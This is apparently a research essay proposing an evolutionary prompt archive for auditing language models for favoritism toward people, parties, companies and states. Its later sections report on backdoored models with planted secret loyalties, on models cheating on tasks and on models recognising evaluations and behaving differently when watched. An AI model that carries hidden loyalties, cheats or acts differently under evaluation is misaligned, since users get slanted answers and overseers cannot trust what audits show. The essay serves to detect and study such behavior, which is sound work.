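Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are contestable judgments about when an attribute should matter. These judgments would be even harder in politics, since people disagree about whether a state's human rights record should affect, for example, a summary of its trade policy. An auditor should therefore decide on the labels before seeing results and publish them with the prompts.

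Testing only invariant pairs would leave out many important decisions in which the facts differ, such as which supplier to hire. For these, an auditor can vary the company's record and its name separately. Suppose the prompt asks whether to trust a company with a charity's accounts, and states either that the company has a clean record or that a court convicted it of fraud. The table gives invented figures for the share of answers that say yes.

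| Record in the prompt | Alder | Birch | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fraud conviction | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If Birch really has a conviction and Alder doesn't, a simple name swap would show a difference of 0.7 but not how much of it the conviction justifies. The full table shows that the same conviction lowers Alder's score by 0.2 and Birch's by 0.7, so the model applies a double standard. Abboud and colleagues similarly swapped the aggressor and the target in invented conflicts. The method is weaker for famous entities, because the model's training data may contradict the stated record.

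### Differences in long answers

Yes-or-no tests can miss favoritism that appears only in longer answers. Demir and colleagues trained a model to produce similar word probabilities for both prompts in a pair. It did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests, but much less well when it wrote full answers. When a white user asked how to save money, one version of the model gave general advice about budgeting and investing. When a Black user asked the same question, it also recommended churches and Black-led financial institutions.

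Comparing long answers requires a judge, which may also be biased. Demir and colleagues had a reward model, which scores response quality, rate identical responses under both prompts in a pair. It scored the response higher under the white prompt in 69 percent of the comparisons by race, and under the male prompt in 74 percent of those by gender.

To cancel this preference in training, they rewrite one of the two responses so that it refers to the other group, then score both under the same prompt. An auditor could do the same by changing "Birch" to "Alder" in the second answer and asking the judge to compare two answers about Alder. This works well for invented bakeries, but an answer about a real company may mention its founder or products. Those details would reveal the original name or make the rewritten answer false.

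## Designing an archive to find favoritism toward people, parties or states

Nobody appears to have published an archive that selects prompts by how strongly they reveal favoritism toward named people, parties, companies or states, so the design below is a proposal. Its cost and accuracy figures are calculated and have not been tested in a trial.

Several projects come close to this design. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) fills an archive with attacks on language models, but labels its cells by attack strategy and text encoding. *GenFair* (2025) mutates test cases to expose unfair treatment of groups, for example by sex or race. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) searches for readable prompts that draw the most biased output, but it tests image generators. *BiasScope* (2026) repeatedly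 proposes and tests new biases in models used as judges. The pipeline of Arcuschin and colleagues is probably the closest, since it builds matched pairs automatically, but it works through a list of attributes instead of evolving prompts.

### A fitness score that compares names

Favoritism rarely shows in one response, so each candidate in this archive is a prompt template with a slot for a name, such as "X filed its safety report two weeks late. Should the regulator fine it?" The auditor fills the slot with each of 20 comparable entities, and the fitness measures how differently the target model treats them.

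Let S(e) be the average score of the responses about entity e, where a higher score means more favorable treatment. The preference gap for that entity is

G(e) = S(e) − (average of S over the other entities)

Half the responses answer the template and half answer a paraphrase of it. The paraphrase baseline B is the average amount by which an entity's score changes, in either direction, between the two wordings. The fitness of template t is

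F(t) = (largest |G(e)|) − B

The absolute value lets the search find entities that the model treats either unusually badly or unusually well. The archive also records which entity had the largest gap and in which direction.

Here are invented scores out of 10 for two templates, with only four companies to keep the example short.

| Company | Template 1 | Template 1, reworded | Template 2 | Template 2, reworded |
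|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Birch | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Cedar | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Dogwood | 5.1 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 4.3 |

If the auditor used only the original wordings, Alder would lead the other companies by 2.9 points on template 1 and 2.6 on template 2, so both templates would appear to show about the same favoritism. Averaged over both wordings, Alder's lead is 2.6 on template 1 and 0.5 on template 2. Subtracting the baselines of 0.35 and 2.5 gives a fitness of 2.25 for template 1 and −2.0 for template 2. The search keeps template 1 and drops template 2, whose scores mostly reflect the model's sensitivity to wording.

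For yes-or-no questions, the score can be the share of favorable answers. Longer answers need a judge. Abboud and colleagues used one that reads two responses to the same facts, rates the inconsistency and names the country that comes out better. It may give a high rating only if it can support the difference with quotations. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a similar judge for paired left-wing and right-wing topics, which gives a score from 0 to 2 and a direction.

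Judging responses in pairs requires too many comparisons during the search. Twenty entities make 190 pairs, so with ten responses per entity, each candidate would need 1,900 comparisons, versus 200 ratings if each response is rated separately. A reasonable compromise is to rate responses separately during the search, with the names masked, and use the pairwise judge only for the templates that win.

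### Four axes

| Axis | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Task | rate, summarize, recommend, draft, check a claim, forecast, choose as an agent, answer an open question | 8 |
| Stakes for the entity | little; money or reputation; legal liability or political power | 3 |
| What the prompt reveals about the user | nothing; a job or political leaning | 2 |
| Language | five languages, including those of the main entities | 5 |

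The stakes and the user details together make six contexts, so the grid has 8 × 6 × 5 = 240 cells.

Task is the archive dimension with the best supporting evidence. In existing audits, the scores of far-right politicians and the effect of Chinese prompts depended on the task, so an archive with only one task could miss such differences.

There is also good evidence for a language axis. Lim and Röttger found that language mattered most on Chinese issues, particularly sovereignty and human rights, while a model's country of origin better predicted its answers on American governance and foreign policy. Since Mandarin shifted models toward China far more than Portuguese did, the five languages should include the languages of the entities being tested.

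The archive should have an axis for user details because models adapt to the person asking, as they did when a questionnaire appeared to come from a conservative Republican. The detail has to be the same for every entity. If a prompt about one party comes from its supporter and a prompt about another comes from a neutral reader, the two are no longer matched probes.

The stakes axis is the most speculative. A model with a hidden loyalty would presumably act on it when its principal has something to gain or lose, but ordinary favoritism from training data may not depend on the stakes. If a first run shows no difference along this axis, the auditor should replace the axis.

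This archive deliberately leaves out attack style, an axis in most red-teaming archives, because a favoritism audit is meant to test how the model responds to ordinary requests. A prompt that orders the model to play a loyal party official mainly tests whether it follows instructions.

### The procedure

The loop follows the one Samvelyan and colleagues designed, with changes to the mutation and the scoring.

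1. Choose entities: list 20 of the same kind and of similar prominence, such as heads of government.
2. Start: write a few templates by hand for each task, with a marked slot for the name.
3. Pick a parent and a cell: take a stored template at random, then draw a different cell for the new one.
4. Mutate: have a language model rewrite the parent once per axis, leaving the slot as it is. A simple program rejects the result if the slot is missing or if the text contains any of the 20 names.
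5. Filter: reject the candidate if it is too similar to its parent.
6. Check the names: fill the slot with all 20 names and have a judge confirm that each prompt makes sense and that no known fact justifies a different answer for one of them.
7. Paraphrase: write one rewording with the same meaning and the same slot.
8. Ask: for each name, collect five responses to the template and five to the paraphrase, each in a fresh conversation.
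9. Score: replace the name in each response with "X", rate the responses and compute the fitness.
10. Place: store the template if its cell is empty or its fitness is higher than the elite's. Keep all 200 scores with it.

Suppose the parent prompt is "Summarize this notice: X filed its safety report two weeks late." The new cell specifies a draft, legal stakes and a user with a stated job. The mutator might write, "I'm a reporter. Draft a paragraph on the regulator's case against X, which filed its safety report two weeks late." The request is different, but any company's name can still replace X.

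Step 6 is probably the weakest point. The search rewards templates with large gaps, and the easiest way to get a large gap is to ask about something that really differs between the entities. A question about travel safety would score higher than almost any question about press releases. Even without such pressure, many attributes proposed in Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline failed a similar check. Because the search will keep returning to whatever the check lets through, people should read the winning templates early in the run and tighten the check whenever one exploits a real difference.

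Templates are more useful when the text determines the answer regardless of which name fills the slot, as in those written by Elbouanani and colleagues. They also had native speakers check the translations, and spelled out party names so that "Democrats" always meant the American party. An archive in five languages needs the same precautions, since a literal translation could turn a party's name into an ordinary adjective.

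The choice of entities matters as much. Elbouanani and colleagues selected politicians by how often news articles mentioned them, and chose companies from ten industries and a range of regions and ownership types. Politicians, parties, companies and states need separate lists, because few templates suit both a senator and a bank. Auditing all four therefore requires four archives and about four times the resources of auditing one.

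An auditor may not be able to tell whether a model is reacting to a politician or to the politician's party. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, handled a similar problem by changing a patient's stated gender while keeping the original name, and by removing both in another version. An auditor could likewise keep an invented politician's name and change only the party, or remove the name and keep the party. A version that says only "a senator" would give a neutral baseline.

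### Questions that name nobody

Templates with a slot can't reproduce the Grok 4 episode, because the question that revealed the favoritism did not mention Elon Musk. So the grid reserves one of its eight tasks for open questions, such as "Which payment service should I add to my website?" The target answers the question and its paraphrase 100 times each. An entity's score is the share of responses that recommend it or, if the target can search the web, the share in which the target looks it up.

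*Distill to Detect* (2026) similarly advises its auditing model to ask one very short question at a time, reset the conversation after each answer and, after 15 to 20 answers, look for anything that comes up far more often than expected by chance. The reset matters because earlier messages can hide a slight preference.

The auditor can judge fairness by comparing the target's shares with those of other models. An even split among 20 entities would be a poor standard because a well-known payment service will naturally come up more often than an obscure one. This comparison changes the scale of the fitness, but it doesn't disrupt the search because templates compete only within their own cell.

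### Two places to put the entities

The design above tests all 20 entities on every template. The alternative is to make the entity a fifth axis, so that every entity has its own elite in every situation. Evaluating a candidate then requires responses about that entity and about a comparison group. With four comparison names and ten responses per name, each candidate requires 50 responses.

| | Entity as an axis | All entities in the fitness |
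|---|---|---|
| Cells | 240 × 20 = 4,800 | 240 |
| Names tested per candidate | 5 | 20 |
| Responses per candidate | 50 | 200 |
| Responses for one candidate per cell | 240,000 | 48,000 |
| Responses for 20 candidates per cell | 4,800,000 | 960,000 |

One candidate per cell is too few for an adequate search, and even 20 is far fewer than the 320 or more that Rainbow Teaming tried. For any number of candidates per cell, adding an entity axis multiplies the total number of candidates by five.

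Using few comparison names also makes each gap depend heavily on which names are chosen. If one of four comparison companies scores 2 points below normal, the gap for the entity under test rises by 0.5. With 19 comparison companies, it rises by about 0.1. But a template that only has to suit five names can be more specific. A question about a disputed sea border makes sense for a handful of states, so a search that requires templates to fit 20 names would reject it and could miss favoritism that appears only in such questions.

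Scoring all the entities together can also hide weaker preferences, because each cell keeps only the template with the largest gap, and one entity that draws strong reactions everywhere can account for most of those gaps. One test in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) counts how often models attribute a counterfactual "against" vote to each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Three of the four models chose Russia most often. For the Mistral model, the average count was 584 for Russia and 36 for China, the next highest. In an archive built against such a model, Russia might produce the largest gap in nearly every cell, and a modest preference for another state would not show up. The fourth model, GPT-4o-mini, chose the United States most often, so dropping Russia from the list would not solve the problem for every target.

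The auditor can fix this by storing the best template for each entity in each cell, since every candidate already has a gap for all 20 entities. This gives 4,800 entries, as many as with an entity axis, and requires no extra responses. Each template must still suit all 20 entities, but one entity's best template no longer displaces another's.

Starting with this combination seems better. If the results suggest favoritism toward one entity, a second search can concentrate on it, with more specific templates and a smaller comparison group. That search requires 240 × 50 = 12,000 responses per round of candidates. In either layout, only the open questions can reveal favoritism toward an entity that isn't on the list.

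### Why the winning gaps are too large

An archive keeps winners, and when scores are noisy, some winners are merely lucky. Suppose that individual responses have scores with a standard deviation of 1, and that the auditor compares two names with ten responses each. The standard error of the gap is

√(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.45

Now suppose the model treats both names identically and the search tries 20 templates in a cell. Each gap is pure chance and averages zero. But the largest of 20 such gaps is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above zero:

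1.87 × 0.45 ≈ 0.84

The cell therefore ends up with a template that appears to show a preference of 0.84 standard deviations, which researchers would usually call large. The full design makes the problem slightly worse. Comparing one entity with 19 others has a smaller standard error, about 0.32, but each candidate now has 20 gaps, any of which could be large in either direction. The largest of all 400 gaps would average about 1.0 standard deviations, before subtracting the paraphrase baseline.

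Ignoring the sign of an effect also inflates the average, because chance differences no longer cancel out. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) swapped details such as gender in the profiles of simulated survey respondents. With 100 respondents, the absolute effect size would average about 0.09 even if the swap did nothing. The paraphrase baseline in the fitness has the same bias, since it averages the size of changes regardless of direction. The fitness is good enough for ranking candidates but not for reporting results.

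Lucky winners also harm the search itself. If a template with no real effect holds its cell with a measured gap of 0.84, a new template with a true gap of 0.5 would beat it only 22 percent of the time. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scores in an archive can become more and more unrealistic, because only an even luckier solution can replace a lucky one. According to *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023), lucky solutions can end up making up most of the archive.

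### Retesting during the search

Flageat and colleagues' remedy, Extract-MAP-Elites, uses 25 percent of each round's evaluations to retest stored solutions. It removes some solutions from the archive, evaluates them again, and has them compete for a place based on all their evaluations so far. Each cell holds up to eight solutions during the search, so that a good substitute is ready if an elite that scored well by luck loses its place. On standard benchmarks, the method did at least as well as the best earlier method for each task.

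In the favoritism archive, a budget of 20 evaluations per cell would then cover 15 new templates and five retests. Even one retest helps a lot, because the template with no real effect would score about zero on it, lowering its average from 0.84 to 0.42. The template with a true gap of 0.5 would now beat it 57 percent of the time.

Language-model archives have used a lighter version. Guo and colleagues keep three evaluations of each entry, compare medians and retest 10 percent of the elites in each generation. Another method, Deep-Grid, lets any new solution replace a stored one, even one with a higher score. Flageat and Cully note that it has trouble converging on the best solutions, so it seems poorly suited to an archive that can test only about 20 candidates per cell.

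### Testing the winners on new prompts

Retesting during the search reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because the lucky first score stays in the average. The reported gaps should therefore come only from responses collected after the search ends. Flageat and Cully do something similar in robotics, evaluating every elite another 512 times and building a "corrected archive" from the medians. Doing that here would take 240 × 20 × 512 responses, about 2.5 million, which is more than the search itself requires.

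Testing only the most promising results takes less work. The auditor could take the 50 templates with the highest fitness, write down which entity the model seems to favor or disfavor in each, and then run two checks on new data.

The first collects new responses to the same template. It shows whether the gap was due to chance, but not whether it depends on the template's wording.

The second uses held-out templates, which are new prompts about the same kind of situation that did not descend from the winner. The auditor might write 100 of these for each of the 50 results and, for each template, collect one response about the suspected entity and two about others on the list. That adds 50 × 100 × 3 = 15,000 responses to the 960,000 in the search. Averaging over 100 wordings also removes most of the sensitivity to wording that the paraphrase baseline estimates.

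Arcuschin and colleagues similarly kept the two stages apart, proposing each bias from only 30 applications and then testing it on 766 to 2,500. BiasScope also validates the biases it discovers on a separate test dataset.

The auditor must still correct for the number of tests. With 50 tests, the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. If the auditor skipped the selection and tested every entity in every cell, the 4,800 tests would lower the threshold to about 0.00001. The milder correction is valid because the auditor chooses the hypotheses on old data and tests them on new data.

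With 100 held-out templates, the standard error is √(1/100 + 1/200) ≈ 0.12, and a result needs a gap of about 0.40 to pass. A true gap of that size would pass only half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of confirming a gap of 0.2, the auditor would need about 640 templates per result, and more if the gap varies between templates. Testing in stages and stopping early reduces the number of calls, and Arcuschin and colleagues saved about a third of theirs this way.

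If a template passes the first check but fails the second, on held-out templates, the gap is real but narrow. It may come from a quirk of phrasing, or the model may have a loyalty that only certain words activate. Testing small variations on the template, such as replacing one phrase at a time, can help tell the two apart. An auditor who discarded every template that failed the second check would also discard the narrow loyalties that are the reason for using an adaptive search.

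### Cells where the search finds nothing

A finished archive will probably have many cells with no confirmed gap, but these are not evidence of fairness. Much can remain undiscovered even when the search has covered 95 percent of the grid, as Shihab and Afrin (2026) show in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They used MAP-Elites to attack models that score the steps of mathematical reasoning, and also ran a simulation in which they knew how severe the worst failure in each of 576 cells was.

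The simulation let the search cover part of the grid, repaired every covered cell, and recorded the worst failure left anywhere, scaled so that the original worst failure equals 1.

| Cells covered and repaired | Worst failure left |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

Coverage limits the average failure and the share of cells that can still be bad, but not how bad the worst cell can be. That cell matters a great deal for favoritism, because a model loyal to one candidate might be impartial in 239 of 240 cells and decisively favor that candidate in the other.

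The first argument has a similar flaw. Shihab and Afrin note that finding one elite in a cell gives only a lower bound on how bad the worst prompt there could be. If an auditor tries 20 templates in a cell and confirms no gap, the auditor can report that result but can't conclude that no template would reveal one. Shihab and Afrin recommend separate figures for the cells that the search tried and the cells in which it found a real failure. A favoritism archive should include both figures and the number of candidates tried per cell.

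They also prove a guarantee under stronger assumptions. If severity can change by at most L per unit of distance between prompts, every possible prompt lies within distance r of a tested one, and no tested prompt has a severity above ε, then no possible prompt has a severity above ε + L × r. In practice this bound may be very loose. With the steepest slope Bhatt and colleagues measured, L × r would be nearly the whole range of scores even if every possible prompt lay within one cell's width of a tested one.

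### Making the degree of bias an axis

The design so far sorts templates by situation and selects them for bias. An auditor could also sort by bias and select for another quality. *Understanding trade-offs in classifier bias with quality-diversity optimization* (Jaramillo, Squires and Togelius, 2024) does this with an archive of small neural networks that predict promotions or incomes. In the promotion experiments, one axis is the rate at which a network predicts promotion for women divided by the rate for men, and the other is the same ratio for younger and older employees. Fitness is accuracy, so the finished map shows the most accurate network found for each combination of biases.

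They marked a "fair zone" in which both ratios lie between 0.8 and 1.25. This range follows a rule of thumb in American employment law that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. In one dataset, the employer had promoted 65 percent of men and 35 percent of women. The most accurate network was right 68.8 percent of the time but predicted promotion for women at only 24 percent of the men's rate. The best network in the fair zone was right 64.8 percent of the time and predicted promotion for women at 83 percent of the men's rate. Across all six datasets, moving to the fair zone lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average.

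A similar archive of prompts could use the task as one axis and the size and direction of the preference gap for one entity as the other. Fitness could be a judge's rating of how ordinary the prompt is, so each cell would hold the most ordinary request that produces a given degree of favoritism on a given task. This would help developers because a gap of 0.5 on a question that thousands of people ask every day matters more than a larger gap on a contrived prompt. The archive would also keep prompts with no gap or a gap in the opposite direction, which the main design discards.

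If the gap itself is an axis, noise can affect a template's cell as well as its fitness. In the main design it affects only fitness, because the task, stakes, user details and language that determine the cell are all in the text. With steps of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.32, a template with no real gap would land in the correct step only 24 percent of the time. Many such templates would land in the cells for large gaps, where they would face little competition. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls an archive whose solutions may be in the wrong cells an "illusory archive". The gap is therefore more suitable as an axis in a second stage, after the main search has found a real gap and the auditor can collect several hundred responses per name.

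One dataset that Jaramillo and colleagues built also shows how an average can hide bias on such a map. The employer had promoted 67 percent of young men and older women, but only 33 percent of older men and young women. Men and women had equal overall promotion rates, as did young and older people. A network that copied these decisions perfectly would sit at the center of the fair zone, even though being young doubled a man's chances of promotion and halved a woman's. The same could happen with prompts if the axis averaged gaps over several languages or kinds of user. A model that favored a party when the user seemed to support it, and disfavored it equally when the user seemed to oppose it, would appear neutral.

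## Testing the method on models with planted loyalties

When a favoritism archive for an ordinary model contains no confirmed gaps, researchers can't tell whether the model is impartial or the search was too weak. They can measure how often the method detects favoritism only by running it on models whose preferences they already know, which in practice means models with a deliberately planted preference.

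### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 such models. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviors that it rarely admits to. Four models share each behavior, and they differ in how hard they are to audit. Three of the behaviors are forms of favoritism:

- Secret Loyalty: the model has a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.
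- Contextual Optimism: the model gives researchers at the AI company Anthropic only positive feedback, and treats everyone else normally.
- Self Promotion: the model summarizes information in ways that make it look good.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is an AI agent that chats with the target model and sometimes has an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten predictions about the hidden behavior, and a classifier checks whether any of them is right. Each tool gets 16 runs on each model.

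Ten predictions would be far too many for a favoritism audit, because ten random guesses from a list of 20 entities would include the principal half the time. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behavior, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model.

### Which tools helped the agent

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
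| Many varied contexts in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied requests, each with the start of an answer for the target to finish | 51.6% |
| No added tool | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 test conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Shifting the target's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

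The best three tools all use a second model to write up to 100 different prompts at once. Without that help, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. This result is encouraging for the archive approach, which also supplies many varied prompts. But Sheshadri and colleagues did not test a tool that sends such prompts through ordinary chat, as an archive does. The best tools also need forms of access that many commercial models don't offer.

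The gains depended heavily on the type of model. Continuing varied texts revealed the behavior in 83 and 87 percent of runs on the two easier types. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate across tools was 22 percent.

Sheshadri and colleagues give no separate success rate for the Russia models in the paper's discussion. They used two of these four models while developing the tools, so results for that behavior may be slightly optimistic. They describe how the agent detected Contextual Optimism, which it rarely found through ordinary chat. When the target had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated users from different AI companies. It identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

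An archive of matched probes could miss this behavior, because the model favors the person asking, not the company in the question. A template such as "I work at X. What do you think of my draft?" would reveal it if Anthropic were on the list of entities. Using this template would require changing the archive's design, which currently keeps the user's details the same for every entity.

Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the target only about a third as many prompts of their own as agents without them. They found one behavior, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs instead of 60. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve high-stakes sabotage, so the summaries led the agents toward those topics. An archive's axes could steer its readers in the same way.

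The agents also sometimes misread evidence they had. Some summaries clearly described a model that became more enthusiastic as the conversation went on, which was the planted behavior, but the agents took it for flattery. A trial of the archive should therefore check both whether the grid contains a revealing template and whether the auditor names the right principal.

Models with planted loyalties may be easier to audit than real cases. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on a narrow subject leaves traces in its internal activity that others can use to identify the subject. A preference that arose gradually from ordinary training data might leave no such traces. A high detection rate on planted models is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit for real cases than as a prediction.

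### How widely a loyalty activates and what it does

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* classifies loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behavior. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do for the principal, from one fixed action to whatever seems useful at the time. These examples are invented:

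| | One fixed action | Any helpful action |
|---|---|---|
| Activates rarely | When asked about price-fixing, the model says that Birch Energy did nothing wrong | When asked about price-fixing, the model picks whatever argument suits Birch best |
| Activates widely | The model recommends Birch whenever someone needs an energy supplier | The model looks for ways to help Birch in every conversation |

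The loyalty in AuditBench's Russia models activates fairly widely, since policy discussions are a broad subject. A good result on these models would therefore be weak evidence that the method can find loyalties that activate rarely. According to the LessWrong post *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais*, existing research covers only part of the space that the two dimensions define.

Activation breadth affects how many of the archive's cells contain a preference gap and how easy the gap is to find within each cell. Action breadth affects whether the score detects the gap. A model that always recommends Birch will show a gap in the recommendation cells. A model that chooses how to favor Birch might leave its recommendation unchanged and omit a competitor's best product. A judge that rates only the answer's tone would miss that omission.

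Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues also propose testing a prioritized list of possible principals, using situations where each principal's interests are at stake, along with matched controls. Likely candidates are actors with the means and motive to tamper with a model. The entities used for comparison don't have to be suspects.

The list of possible principals matters because *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who did not know the principal failed to detect a narrow loyalty. An archive would test 20 possible principals at once, but it could detect the loyalty only if the right principal were on the list and a template activated the loyalty.

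### How often random probes miss a rare condition

Suppose that a share p of the situations in a cell reveal the favoritism, and that the auditor tests n situations drawn independently at random. The chance of missing it every time is

P(miss) = (1 − p)^n

If favoritism appears in 1 percent of situations, the probability of missing it is 0.99^50 ≈ 0.61 with 50 probes and 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05 with 300. The table gives this probability for other values.

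| Share of situations that reveal it | 20 probes | 50 probes | 300 probes | 3,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 74% | 5% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance of at least one hit takes about 3/p probes.

The favoritism archive has 20 templates per cell, so the first column of figures applies to it. If its templates were independent, it would miss a condition that 1 percent of templates meet in a given cell 82 percent of the time. Testing 300 templates per cell would take 240 × 300 × 200 = 14.4 million responses, compared with 960,000 for 20 templates.

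The auditor could spread the original budget more thinly. Its 4,000 responses per cell are enough to test 300 templates once with each of 13 names, and the auditor could then retest the templates with the largest gaps. This works only if the favoritism is strong enough to stand out in a single response, so it is better at catching a model that flatly excuses Birch than one that is slightly kinder to it.

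The 82 percent figure applies to favoritism confined to one cell. If 1 percent of the situations in each of the 240 cells reveal the favoritism, the 4,800 templates will almost certainly include some that do.

### When a search does better than random probing

A search uses earlier results to decide what to try next, so those results need to show whether it is getting closer to its target. Suppose two models favor Birch Energy on price-fixing. The table shows invented preference gaps, on a 10-point scale, for templates increasingly close to that subject.

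| Situation | Gradual loyalty | Sharp loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| X raises its prices | 0.3 | 0 |
| A regulator reviews X's prices | 1.0 | 0 |
| X agrees on prices with a competitor | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With the gradual loyalty, the template about the regulator can win its cell and become a parent, and its descendants are more likely to mention price-fixing. With the sharp loyalty, the scores of a question about a price review and one about office furniture differ only by noise, so the search selects templates by chance.

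The search can have a large advantage over random sampling when near-misses count. Suppose 1 percent of random templates reveal the full gap, another 10 percent reveal a weaker one, and one in ten rewrites of a weaker template reveals the full gap. Twenty random templates have an 88 percent chance of including a weaker one, and 20 rewrites of that template have an 88 percent chance of revealing the full gap. The search therefore has about a 77 percent chance of finding the full gap with 40 templates, compared with 33 percent for 40 random templates. This calculation assumes that the search can tell the weaker gap from noise, which would not always be true with ten responses per name.

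For a sharp condition, a search may do worse than random probing. Rewritten templates resemble their parents, which the similarity filter only partly prevents, so 50 of them may cover only ten distinct situations. If the condition holds in 1 percent of situations, testing ten independent ones misses it 90 percent of the time, while testing 50 misses it 61 percent of the time.

Once a template activates a sharp loyalty, the search becomes useful again, because mutation can carry the condition into other cells and show how far the favoritism extends. But further search doesn't help an auditor who only wants to know whether the loyalty exists, because the template has already revealed it.

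Someone who plants a loyalty can choose how abruptly it appears as prompts change, which limits how reliably any search can find it. Favoritism that a model picks up by accident from its training data seems more likely to vary gradually across prompts, since nobody designed its boundaries. If so, an archive would be better at finding accidental favoritism than planted loyalties.

### Prompts that look like tests

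All of these calculations assume that the model behaves in an audit as it does in ordinary use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. In 96 percent of the runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December. This does not show that the model acted differently as a result, and the evidence about behavior is mixed.

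*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes an experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. For the previous version, the rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

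OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. The six models they studied behaved worse in safety tests than in real use, so test awareness does not always make a model look better. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect objectives shifted the results in opposite directions. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behavior also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the two findings may be compatible.

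If the objective is what matters, matched probes have an advantage. Each prompt names one company and goes into a fresh conversation, so the model never sees the other 19 versions. Asking the model to compare two parties reveals much more about what is being tested.

The wording could still make the model suspect a test, especially after many mutations. A template might end up as "I'm a retired reporter and amateur sailor. Draft a memo in the style of a regulator about X's third late safety report," which few real users would write. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, the model on which AuditBench is based. The classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones and correctly identified existing safety tests as tests. An auditor with access to a model's internals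 could apply such a classifier to the archive to see whether templates look more artificial as the search goes on.

The search may correct some of this. If a model suppresses its favoritism on prompts that resemble tests, artificial templates will show no gap, and the search will replace them with more natural ones. But if every template in a cell looks artificial, the model will seem impartial there.

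Reading the model's answers for signs of suspicion isn't enough. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Even evidence from inside the model can leave it unclear how test awareness affects behavior. By Anthropic's measure, test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behavior.

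An auditor can measure the effect by rerunning the winning templates with an added line to tell the model that the test checks whether it treats companies equally. If the gaps shrink, the model adjusts its behavior when it is told the objective, and the cells without gaps deserve less trust. If the gaps don't shrink, either the model doesn't adjust or it had already inferred the objective.

### A comparison at equal budget

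An archive is worth its complexity only if it finds more than simpler methods do at the same cost. PAIR, which has no archive, nearly matched MAP-Elites' coverage on one model, so the archive's advantage needs testing. A trial could use a smaller grid of 24 cells (eight tasks by three levels of stakes) and the same 20 entities for each method.

| | Archive | Random probes | Fixed grid |
|---|---|---|---|
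| Source of templates | a model rewrites stored templates | a model writes each one from scratch | people write and check them beforehand |
| Template tests per cell | 20, including retests | 20 | 5 |
| Responses per entity in each test | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Total responses | 96,000 | 96,000 | 96,000 |

The budget should also count calls to the mutator and judge, since the archive uses more of them. Each method then tests its strongest results on held-out templates and outputs one entity or none. The main results would be the share of planted models for which it outputs the right principal and the share of clean models for which it outputs any entity.

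The archive should do best on gradual loyalties. Random probes should do at least as well on sharp ones, and the fixed grid may do best on favoritism that is weak but widespread, because it measures each template more precisely. If the archive doesn't do best even on gradual loyalties, auditors should use one of the methods that need fewer resources.

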